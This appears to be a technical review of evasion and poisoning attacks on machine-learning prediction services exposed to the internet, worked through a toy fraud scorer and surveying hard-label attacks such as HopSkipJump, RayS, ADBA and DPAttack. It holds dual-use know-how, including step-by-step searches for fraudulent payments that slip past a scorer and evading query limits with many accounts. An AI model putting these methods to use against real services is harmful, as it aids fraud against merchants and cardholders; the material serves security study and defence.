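# Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Prediction Services Exposed to the Internet

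## How a prediction service works, and how it can be attacked

A prediction service is a program that holds a trained machine-learning model and answers requests with the model's predictions. Payment companies use these services to score card payments for fraud, and security firms use them to tell malicious files from harmless ones. A client is any person or program that calls the service through its network interface, the serving API. A query is one request together with its response.

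Someone usually gains when a prediction is wrong, such as a fraudster whose payment goes through. An evasion attack changes an input so that an unchanged model gives the wrong output for it. A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from, so that the model itself becomes wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the demonstration of evasion against linear spam filters to 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy of attacks in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025.

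### The path of one request

A model in a research project often lives on one computer, where a data scientist runs each step by hand on a fixed dataset. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares this setup with the production platforms of Uber and Google. It lists fifteen components of a typical production system, and the model file is only one of them.

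Suppose an online shop wants to know whether to accept a card payment. Its software sends the fraud-scoring service a request with the amount, the card details, and the billing and delivery addresses. The request first reaches a gateway, a server at the edge of the operator's network that checks the client's credentials, counts its requests and passes the valid ones to the serving API. The API checks that every field is present and correctly formatted. Input preparation then turns the fields into features, the numerical values that the model takes as input, such as the distance between the two addresses.

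Many useful features are missing from the request, such as how much a card has spent in the past day. The service looks these up in a feature store, a database that supplies inputs for both training and live prediction. Sharing one store keeps the two consistent, but its values are always somewhat old. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines the freshness gap as the delay between an event and its appearance in the looked-up features, and gives fraud detection as a field where a long gap directly costs money. The gap can be long by design. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), the system that ranks stores for a delivery service receives some features every few hours and others once a day.

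The model turns the assembled features into a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at the payments company Ant International, where every card payment triggers one scoring request. A feature platform computes the features of the current payment and retrieves the history of the user, card and device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. It also looks up a summary of the user's links to other users, which an offline job computed earlier. The model service then returns a risk score in 47 milliseconds on average. A third system, the strategy platform, combines the score with the rules in force and a cap on the share of payments the company will interfere with, which was 0.5% in its trial. The whole process, including any security check an operator adds, must finish within 250 milliseconds.

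The decision rule is separate from the model, so an operator can change what the service blocks without retraining the model. Stripe, another payments company, gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or above counts as high risk by default, and Stripe blocks such payments unless the merchant chooses otherwise. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how a merchant can change the threshold.

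After responding, the service writes the query to a log. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes how Amazon's hosting platform can capture a hosted model's inputs and outputs without any change to the model's code. The operator attaches an identifier to each request. When the actual outcome becomes known, the operator stores it under the same identifier so that the platform can match it to the prediction.

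### A fraud scorer with two features

Real fraud models use hundreds of inputs, too many to work through on paper. A model with two is enough to make the terms exact. Let x₁ be the amount of a payment in hundreds of dollars and x₂ the distance between billing and delivery address in thousands of kilometres. The model computes

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

and the service blocks the payment when s is above 0.

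Payment A is an order for $200 with delivery 2,000 kilometres from the billing address, so x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. Its score is 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, and the service blocks it. Payment B is an order for $100 with delivery 1,000 kilometres away. Its score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, and the service accepts it.

The service can report these results as scores or as hard labels. A score is a number that expresses how confident the model is, such as 4 for payment A and −3 for payment B. A hard label names only the chosen class, "blocked" or "accepted". A client who receives scores can tell that a payment with s = 0.1 was almost accepted, but a client who receives only hard labels cannot distinguish it from a payment with s = 40, because both are labelled "blocked".

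The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to the other. In this example it is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. An order for $200 with delivery 1,000 kilometres away lies exactly on the line, and the service accepts it because its score of 0 is not above the threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 2 would shift the line outwards, and the service would accept somewhat riskier payments. The shortest distance from a payment to the original line is |s| divided by √(3² + 4²), or |s|/5, so payment A lies 0.8 units from the boundary and payment B 0.6. In linear models, this distance is always proportional to the size of the score. A neural network's boundary curves through a space with one dimension per feature, and its score is a much rougher guide to distance.

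Now let the person behind payment A order for $150 instead and name a delivery address 1,300 kilometres away. The new input is x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1.3, its score is 4.5 + 5.2 − 10 = −0.3, and the service accepts it. If the payment is still fraudulent, it is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. The alteration is the perturbation, and there are several ways to measure its size:

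- The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old and the new input, here √(0.5² + 0.7²), or about 0.86.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.7.
- The ℓ₀ norm is the number of features that changed, here 2.

Researchers adopted these measures mainly for images, where a small perturbation is one that a human viewer does not notice. They fit payments less well, partly because the measured size of a change depends on the units. If the example had expressed distance in hundreds of kilometres, the same alteration would have an ℓ₂ size of about 7. A fraudster is limited by practical concerns, since a smaller order brings in less money and the goods still have to arrive somewhere the fraudster can collect them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that in security applications, methods borrowed from images tend to produce inputs that could not exist,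 such as network traffic that violates protocol rules.

### The retraining loop

A fraud-detection model gets worse if nobody updates it, because fraudsters and honest customers both change their habits. Operators therefore repeatedly gather new data, train a new model and deploy it, a cycle called the retraining loop. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating this loop, begins with companies that do every step by hand and release a new version a couple of times a year. In an automated loop, retraining can start on a schedule, or when new data arrives, accuracy drops or the incoming data changes markedly.

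A training round begins with records from the log or the feature store. The pipeline first validates the data. If fields are missing or contain unexpected kinds of values, the pipeline stops and people investigate. If the format is fine but the statistics have shifted, Google Cloud treats the shift as a sign that the world has changed and a reason to retrain. This is sensible for ordinary drift, but it also means that someone who can shift the data can prompt retraining.

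Training then produces a candidate model. The pipeline measures its accuracy on test data not used in training, compares it with the current model's accuracy, and checks that the candidate does about equally well on different segments, such as customers from different regions. A candidate that passes goes into the model repository, a database of model versions with their settings and test results. The operator can restore an older version from this repository. Usually the new model first handles a small share of live traffic. If it does well, it takes over the rest, and the queries it receives begin to fill the log.

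The loop also needs labels, the correct answers the model learns from, and fraud labels arrive late and unevenly. The usual label is a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which describes another model at Ant International, notes that blocked transactions cannot produce chargebacks. In the two-feature example, only payment B will eventually get a label, so the scorer's past decisions determine which payments the next model can learn from. To compare models fairly, Ant International let three of them score payments for eight weeks in the summer of 2026 without using those scores to block any payments. Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments, partly to obtain data for later models. Some labels come directly from clients, since merchants can mark a payment as fraudulent and Stripe's models respond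 to that feedback.

Retraining loops run at very different speeds. The delivery ranker in *Balancing Trial and Reorder* retrains daily for each country. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio track recommender that logs each recommendation, joins it to what the user then played, skipped or liked, drops traffic that looks like fraud or bots, and puts an updated model into service every ten minutes. The median time from a user's action to a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. At that speed, no person can inspect the data before the model trains on it, so any protection in the loop must be automatic.

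### What evasion and poisoning change

In the example above, the fraudster got payment A accepted by altering the payment while the formula stayed the same. This is evasion, which happens within a single query while the model is in service. A poisoner changes the formula instead. Suppose false records in the training data cause the next retraining to produce s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15. Payment A, still $200 and 2,000 kilometres, now scores −1 and is accepted, as is every similar payment until someone replaces the model. Because poisoning acts during training, it has no effect until the model is next retrained. That wait is under an hour in a system like Sona and perhaps half a year where people retrain by hand.

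Older papers use other names for the same division. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), for example, distinguishes causative attacks, which interfere with learning, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a finished model. These terms belong to a line of taxonomies that goes back at least to *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Backdoor poisoning combines both kinds of attack. The attacker trains a hidden pattern into the model and later sends inputs that carry it, which requires control over both training data and live inputs.

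Attacks also differ in the damage they do. An attack on integrity makes the service give wrong answers in the particular cases the attacker cares about, while it goes on working for everyone else. An attack on availability makes the service useless. For example, if poisoning turned the formula into s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, payment B would score 5, and the service would block even a $50 order with delivery 500 kilometres away. The operator would have to switch the scorer off. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals availability poisoning, but they call poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs notoriously hard to defend against.

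The meaning of "availability" varies somewhat in the literature. In older papers, it refers to errors so widespread that they affect legitimate inputs too. The NIST taxonomy defines it as disruption of other users' timely and reliable access, which also covers inputs designed to slow the model down or waste energy. Bitton and colleagues classify both wrong answers in bulk and long processing times as denial of service. This is the practical reading for an operator, because a fraud score that arrives after the 250-millisecond limit is no better than a wrong one.

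### The attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy adds privacy as a third goal alongside integrity and availability. In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model. Privacy attacks are a separate subject, but they are relevant to evasion when the extracted information helps the attacker find inputs that the model gets wrong.

The taxonomy also lists six capabilities. Each corresponds to a place in the service.

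| Capability | What it means | Where it lies in a fraud-scoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | The attacker sends inputs and receives labels or scores | The serving API |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs that the deployed model classifies | The fields of a payment request |
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training samples | Logged payments that enter the retraining loop |
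| Label limit | The attacker cannot set the labels of those samples | Chargebacks, which come from cardholders and banks |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | The model repository |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning code or a library it uses | The training pipeline |

An ordinary client has the first two from the start. Control over the training data depends on what the operator feeds back into training, and the last two normally require a break-in or a compromised supplier.

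Attackers differ in what they know about the system as well as in what they can do to it. A white-box attacker knows everything, which in the example means the weights 3 and 4, the constant −10 and the data behind them. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mostly to test a defence against the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps that the service uses amount and distance but not how it weights them. A black-box attacker sees inputs and outputs but none of the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because such attacks use only the interfaces the operator provides for normal use.

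How much a black-box attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the response. Bitton and colleagues distinguish access to scores from access to decisions alone, and commercial services offer both. Stripe gives the merchant, who is its client, a risk level for the payments it evaluates, but reports the numerical score only on certain plans. The person using a stolen card is usually not a client and learns only whether the payment went through, but chooses the amount and the delivery address. An operator that trusts every client may therefore still be scoring inputs that an attacker chose.

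## What opening the interface to untrusted clients adds

A client is untrusted if the operator cannot vouch for its intentions. Opening the serving API to such clients does not change the model, so the two-feature fraud scorer still accepts the same fraudulent payments. But more people can now look for those payments, and they can search faster and send other data into the system while they search.

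### The attack surface of a serving API

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send data to it or get data from it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. For Windows, they picked twenty features that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and weighted each by how likely it was to be attacked. They used their own expertise to choose the features and weights.

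*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced that judgement with a three-part definition. Entry and exit points are the code that receives data from outside the system or sends data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files or database records, that the attacker and the system share.

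In the fraud-scoring service, the code that accepts a request is a direct entry point. Input preparation is an indirect entry point because it receives its data from that code. The code that returns the score and the code that writes the log are exit points. The log and the feature store count as untrusted data whenever a client's actions, such as payments, leave records there. An attacker with no connection to the training pipeline can therefore still send data to it through the log.

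Manadhata and Wing prove that, other things being equal, a system with a larger attack surface admits more potential attacks. Every potential attack on the system with the smaller surface is also possible on the one with the larger surface, along with at least one more. They use "potential attack" very broadly, to cover any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system. They add that a large attack surface probably lets an attacker exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but warn that it does not imply many vulnerabilities.

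The definition fits ordinary software better than it fits a prediction service. An operator who starts returning scores along with hard labels adds no channels, stored data or outward-facing code, so the attack surface stays the same size even though the attacker learns more from each response. The formal model also leaves out the attacker's skill and resources, and therefore the query budget, the number of queries an attacker can make before cost, limits or detection stop the attack. Looking at what a client can do is more useful for these matters.

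### What a client can do

Operators sometimes let untrusted clients reach a service without meaning to. *InferD* (2026), which describes a decoy for studying attacks on AI servers, notes that serving software is often designed for a trusted network, which the operator must provide. Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, has a control page without authentication because its developers expect it to be behind a firewall. Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network.

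Untrusted clients may be able to control a service's models as well as query them, without breaking in. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, strangers can delete the models on an open Ollama server or create new ones with their own instructions.

Clients also choose their inputs, though how freely depends on the interface. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes direct queries, in which the client supplies the feature values, from indirect queries, in which the client supplies raw input such as an email and the service computes the features. With direct queries to the fraud scorer, a client can try any amount and any distance without placing an order. With indirect queries, the client has to find a real address at the right distance. Features from the feature store are even harder to control. For example, a client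 can influence how much a card spent yesterday only by having made purchases with it that day. Several of the commercial services in the study also accepted queries with some features missing, which made some attacks much more effective.

The client can read each output and use it to choose the next input. Amazon's service took about 100 milliseconds per query in 2016, so a client could send 10,000 such queries in sequence in about 17 minutes. If the operator instead ran the same model once a night over stored records, 10,000 rounds of trial and correction would take 27 years. An attacker could submit many variants for a single night, but would have to choose all of them before seeing any result. Methods that search for adversarial examples through repeated queries depend on this feedback.

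Repeated queries were also cheap. Google's minimum price for predictions from another user's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so 10,000 queries could cost as little as $5. A fraudster who can query only by attempting payments can make far fewer queries, because each attempt needs a working card and may get that card blocked.

Operators often limit the number of queries per account, but an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, fifty accounts allow 50,000 while each stays within the limit. The limit therefore protects a service better when clients must sign a contract, as business partners may have to, than when anyone can open a free account with just an email address.

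Finally, clients add data to the service. Each query is recorded in the log, so a client could try to poison the model through its queries if the operator trains on the log. Some clients also supply labels, as Stripe's merchants do with fraud reports and Sona's listeners do by skipping tracks. Some serving software accepts training data directly. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 158 API functions from the documentation of 15 programs for running language models and building applications on them. Ten of these functions start further training or upload data for it.

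### How much one response reveals

A client learns at most log₂ K bits from a response that contains only a hard label naming one of K classes. That is 1 bit for a label of "blocked" or "accepted", and just under 10 bits for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

A response reaches this limit only if the client considers all the labels equally likely beforehand. Suppose a service blocks 0.5% of payments, the cap in Ant International's trial. The label of a randomly chosen payment gives the client −0.005 log₂ 0.005 − 0.995 log₂ 0.995, or about 0.045 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "accepted". A client who picks payments that seem about equally likely to be blocked or accepted learns close to a full bit from each, roughly twenty-two times as much. Being able to choose inputs freely is therefore valuable even when the service returns only hard labels.

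Scores raise the limit considerably. A whole number from 0 to 99, such as Stripe's risk score, can carry up to 6.6 bits. Suppose a model with ten classes returns a score for each to six decimal places, and the scores add up to 1. Nine of them then determine the tenth. Each of the nine can carry nearly 20 bits, so the limit for the list is just under 180 bits, compared with 3.3 for the hard label. The real amount is lower because scores are partly predictable from one another. In 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller provider BigML all returned high-precision scores like these.

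The practical difference is also larger than the number of bits suggests. In the fraud scorer, payment A, for $200 with delivery 2,000 kilometres away, scores 4. Cutting the amount by $10 lowers the score to 3.7, and cutting the distance by 100 kilometres instead lowers it to 3.6. After these three queries, a client who sees scores knows that both changes help and that the cut in distance helps more. If the client also knows that the model is linear, the three scores are enough to work out the weights 3 and 4 and the constant −10. A client who sees hard labels gets "blocked" all three times and learns only that the three payments are on the same side of the decision boundary.

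Withholding scores slows attacks but does not prevent them. When Tramèr and colleagues copied models using only hard labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model. Providers can also reveal information outside the model's responses. BigML published the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature, from which an attacker can learn what an ordinary input looks like.

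### One model in four deployments

An operator can deploy the same fraud model with very different levels of access. In an offline batch, only the operator's scheduled job can call the model, which it does to score stored records. On an internal network, the company's staff and programs can call it. The operator can also give access to authenticated partners, or put the serving API on the open internet.

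| Capability | Offline batch | Internal network | Authenticated partners | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the service | Only the operator's job | Staff, internal programs and intruders already inside | Partners and anyone who steals their credentials | Anyone |
| Choosing inputs freely | Only by getting records into a batch | Yes, for anyone inside | Yes, within the agreed format | Yes, within the format the API accepts |
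| Reading outputs | Only through later consequences | Often scores as well as labels | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the API returns |
| Adapting to the last answer | Once per batch | Immediately | Immediately | Immediately |
| Repeating at scale | As many records as the attacker can submit | Up to the service's capacity | Up to the partner's quota | Up to what price and limits allow |
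| Using many accounts | Many names in the records | Few, each tied to a person or program | Difficult, as each needs a contract | Easy if sign-up is free, needless if there is none |
| Writing to logs or ratings | Through submitted records | Through queries | Through queries and feedback such as fraud reports | Through queries and public ratings |

A partner can send much the same queries as a stranger on the internet, but the operator knows who the partner is, can trace a suspicious series of queries to one contract, and can end that contract. This helps less when the partner is an online shop that passes on its customers' inputs, since the credentials identify only the shop.

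If the serving software has no authentication of its own, one wrong firewall setting can also expose a deployment on the internal network to the open internet. This moves the deployment from the second column of the table to the fourth.

### A mail filter without a public API

Anyone who knows an employee's address can send input to a company's mail filter by emailing that employee, even though the filter has no public serving API. The mail server calls the filter for each incoming message, and only the operator sees the scores. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the mail server is the direct entry point and the filter is an indirect one.

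The sender cannot easily see the filter's output. A reply shows that a message got through, but silence could mean that the filter stopped it or that the recipient ignored it. If the filter belongs to a large webmail provider, the sender can open an account there, send messages to it and get a hard label for each one by checking whether it lands in the spam folder. If the provider also trains on its users' "spam" and "not spam" clicks, the sender can use the same account to supply training labels.

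An outsider can therefore reproduce most of what an API offers, but more slowly and without scores. An operator who closes a public API should expect evasion to take more effort, but should still look for other ways outsiders' data reaches the model.

### Weak models, open access and flawed software

The fraud scorer accepts a fraudulent order for $150 with delivery 1,300 kilometres away. This weakness is in the formula, so it existed before the operator connected the model to any network, and a tester could measure it on an isolated computer.

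A fraudster needs access to the service to exploit the weakness, and the operator may have granted that access on purpose. Even a bug-free service that checks every password can accept the fraudulent order, because the request passes every check that ordinary security software makes.

Flaws in the serving software are a separate problem. Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet, reports several flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let a stranger run commands on the server without logging in. The intruder might then replace a model or steal passwords without finding an input that the model gets wrong. Closing that route takes an update to Langflow rather than retraining the fraud scorer, and the update would not improve the scorer's formula.

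These problems can combine, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model. But evidence of one problem does not establish that another is present. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency, neither of which involves evasion or poisoning.

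### Counts of exposed AI systems in 2026

In October 2026, Censys (2026) announced that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an increase from 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. Censys obtained these counts by scanning the entire public IPv4 address space.

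Most of these systems are not prediction services in the sense used here. The largest group, 113,926 addresses or 43% of the total, runs n8n, which automates office workflows and can connect them to AI models. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that more than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that users connect to their personal accounts.

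The totals also depend on what is counted. In a preview of the same report, Censys gave about 183,000 addresses for October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later, for 43 tools. The growth rate is nearly the same, but the totals are about a tenth higher. Hou and colleagues had already found 320,102 services in April 2025, searching for only 15 programs. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, and identified services by features such as standard port numbers and page titles. Their total includes 24,531 instances of Jupyter, a general programming tool. The different methods almost certainly explain the apparent decline from their total to the later Censys figures.

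*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a Mysterium VPN scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had HTTP authentication. Some of the others may still require a password through the application's own login page. Requiring credentials doesn't guarantee protection either. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests to various AI models, and that 294 of them accepted an example administrator key.

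Few scans check whether a stranger can use the model. The security company Intruder did so by sending "Hello" to open Ollama servers, and was surprised by how many were accessible without authentication and had a model connected. This test shows that outsiders can query a model, which a scan of addresses alone cannot show.

None of these counts shows that a system is open to evasion or poisoning. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports Censys's caution that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised. Of the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, but that figure covers flaws in the software and is based on version numbers. To demonstrate evasion, a researcher would need inputs with known correct labels and would have to find altered versions that the model gets wrong. To demonstrate poisoning,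 the researcher would need to know whether the operator trains on what clients send, which outsiders can rarely see.

The counts can also miss the services that matter most for these attacks, because Censys and Hou et al. search for recognisable traces of particular products. A bank's fraud scorer behind an ordinary web gateway leaves no such trace, even if it scores inputs from thousands of strangers every hour.

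## Evasion by repeated queries

An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can still find inputs it misclassifies by querying the service repeatedly. Each response shows which side of the decision boundary the input is on, and the attacker uses this to choose the next input. Whether the search is practical depends mainly on how many queries it takes.

Write F(x) for the label that the service returns for an input x, and y for the correct label. The attacker wants an altered input x′ with

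F(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and wants to find it within Q queries. The limit ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows, measured in one of the norms introduced earlier, and Q is the query budget. This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes F(x′) = t, where t is a class the attacker picked in advance. The distinction disappears for the fraud scorer, which has only two labels.

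Most experiments use photographs, in which each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1. Researchers fix ε, often at 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each value change by up to 5% of its range. They report the share of images for which the search succeeds within Q queries.

### Searching with scores

A client who receives scores can measure how the score responds to each feature. Let s(x) be the score, h a small step, and eᵢ the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then

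slope in feature i ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h

This is a finite-difference estimate. For payment A, cutting the amount by $10 (h = −0.1) lowered the score from 4 to 3.7. The slope is therefore −0.3 / −0.1 = 3, the weight of the amount in the formula.

The slopes of all the features form the gradient, which the attacker can use to decide how to change each feature to lower the score. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows each feature to change by at most ε. If the model is roughly linear near x, the best step is to change every feature by the full ε, in the direction opposite to the sign of its slope. A white-box attacker can compute this step directly from the model, a technique called the fast gradient sign method.

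When there are many classes, the attacker needs a single number to increase. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, use the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus the log-probability of the correct class. The label changes when this difference rises above zero.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so measuring every slope takes 150,529 queries. At 100 milliseconds per query, the speed of Amazon's service in 2016, that takes more than four hours. The resulting estimate is also accurate only for images close to that photograph.

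Later methods try changes without measuring every slope first. SimBA adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time, and Square Attack places squares of various sizes and colours on the image until the model makes a mistake. Krone and colleagues' method, RIBA, trains a small neural network on the results of earlier queries to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses these predictions to design the next perturbation. The training runs on the attacker's computer, so it needs no extra queries.

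Krone and colleagues compared the three methods on 9,498 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 3,072 colour values each. With a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, the median successful search took 116 queries with SimBA, 67 with Square Attack and 50 with RIBA. One full finite-difference estimate would have taken 3,073 queries. Square Attack and RIBA eventually succeeded on every image.

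### Searching with hard labels

Hard labels hide the slope, because a small change to a blocked payment almost always produces another "blocked". But the attacker can still measure distances. For a direction v of length 1, define

g(v) = min{ r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

The distance g(v) is how far the attacker must move from x in direction v before the label changes. If the label never changes, g(v) is infinite. The search succeeds once it finds a direction for which g(v) is at most ε.

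An order for $400 with delivery 2,000 kilometres away is the point (4, 2) in the fraud scorer's units. Its score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the service blocks it. This example keeps the arithmetic simple by having the attacker search straight towards (4, −4), where the formula gives an accepted score of −14. No real payment has a negative delivery distance, a problem discussed at the end of this section.

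The two points are 6 units apart. The attacker first queries the midpoint, 3 units from the start, and the service accepts it, so the boundary is closer to the start. The service then returns "blocked" at 1.5 and 2.25 units and "accepted" at 2.625. Each answer halves the interval that contains the boundary. After ten halvings, the interval runs from 2.496 to 2.502, a width of 6/2¹⁰, or about 0.006. The exact crossing is at (4, −0.5), 2.5 units from the start.

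There may be a shorter path across the boundary, so the attacker sends four probes, each 0.1 from this crossing. The service blocks the probe with a larger amount, (4.1, −0.5), and the one with a longer delivery distance, (4, −0.4), but accepts the two opposite probes. Lowering either feature therefore helps, so the attacker tries lowering both equally. In this direction, the boundary is only 2.02 units from the start.

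More probes at angles in between show that the boundary falls by 3 units of delivery distance for every 4-unit increase in amount. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and meets it at (2.8, 0.4), exactly 2 units from the start. That point corresponds to a possible payment of $280 with delivery 400 kilometres away.

The first ten halvings and four probes took 14 queries, and measuring each new direction takes about ten more. When the service returns scores, three queries are enough to work out the whole formula.

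### From two features to 150,000

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, derive a formula that shows why the same search is much harder on images. If the boundary is flat near the input,

g(v) = R / cos θ

where R is the shortest distance to the boundary and θ is the angle between v and the shortest way there. In the fraud example R is 2. The first direction had a cosine of 0.8, which gives 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the diagonal had a cosine of 0.99, which gives 2.02.

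When an input has two features, even a badly chosen direction often has a usable cosine, but when it has 150,528 values, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. The cosine of the angle between them is typically 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, so the boundary is nearly 400 times as far away in a random direction as it is along the shortest path. A bound in Liu and colleagues' proof implies that a random direction made of +1s and −1s has less than one chance in 10³²⁶ of reaching a cosine of even 0.1.

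Random probes around a point where the prediction changes improve the attacker's estimate of the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, but slowly. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, combining N probes gives an estimate whose cosine with the true perpendicular is about 0.8·√(N/d), as long as N is much smaller than d. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.02 and 10,000 give about 0.2.

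An attacker can find a perturbation with far fewer queries by changing whole blocks of pixels at once, because neighbouring pixels often affect the model in the same direction. For large photographs, Krone and colleagues design the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarge it, which leaves 3,072 values to choose instead of 150,528.

The ℓ∞ norm allows another shortcut. Effective perturbations under this norm often change every value by the full limit, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. In the fraud example, the diagonal route reaches the boundary when both features have fallen by 1.43. The shortest route in the ℓ₂ norm changes one feature by 1.6, so the diagonal is shorter in the ℓ∞ norm.

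### From the Boundary Attack to ADBA

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, was one of the first methods to need only hard labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes it as a random walk along the boundary that gradually reduces the perturbation. Most random steps make little progress, so the method needs a great many queries.

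HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, chooses its steps more carefully. It repeats the two operations from the fraud example. It probes around a boundary point to estimate the slope there, takes a step, and then uses binary search towards the original image to return to the boundary.

Opt (2019) directly minimises g(v), the distance to the decision boundary in direction v, and Sign-OPT (2020) does so with fewer queries per step. Sign-OPT tilts the current direction slightly and checks only whether the boundary is now closer or farther away. This takes one query, because the attacker can go the old distance in the new direction and see whether the label still changes. The method typically tries 200 tilts before each step.

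RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, works without estimating slopes. It gives every colour value a sign, +1 or −1, starting with +1 for all of them. It then flips the signs in one half of the image at a time, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the blocks shrink to single values at the eighteenth level, but a successful search usually ends long before that.

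RayS measures distances by binary search, although it only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA, which Wang, Zuo and colleagues published in 2025, compares directions in pairs instead. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both candidates at the shortest distance found so far. If only one changes the label, ADBA keeps that one after just two queries. If both change it, ADBA shortens the distance until one fails or the search reaches a fixed number of steps.

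### Starting from the image's own patterns

ADBA still starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Liu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.354 to the first boundary crossing in this direction, about seven times the usual limit of 0.05. With random noise as the starting direction, the average was 0.315 or 0.363, depending on the kind of noise. Their own method, DPAttack, chooses a starting direction without any queries and reduces the average to 0.078.

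DPAttack divides the image into small square blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies across the image. It then generates random noise that is strongest in the most variable patterns, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each pixel value.

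Liu and colleagues altered one pattern at a time in 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and found that models are generally more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones. Coarse patterns also vary most in ordinary photographs, so an attacker can guess a model's weak points from the image alone.

This explanation fits some models better than others. For brightness, the correlation between a model's sensitivity and the variation in the photographs was 0.81 on ViT-B-32, a classifier with a different design, but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The correlations for ResNet-50's colour channels were above 0.9, but Liu and colleagues found that models are much less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The starting direction still works well on ResNet-50, so the correlation cannot fully explain its success.

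In its second stage, DPAttack refines the direction by comparing pairs, as ADBA does, but its blocks follow the starting pattern. It treats each run of neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit, which leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to search. One version uses a fixed block size, and another picks the size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model.

The paper's five theorems connect these searches to the gradient that a hard-label attacker cannot see:

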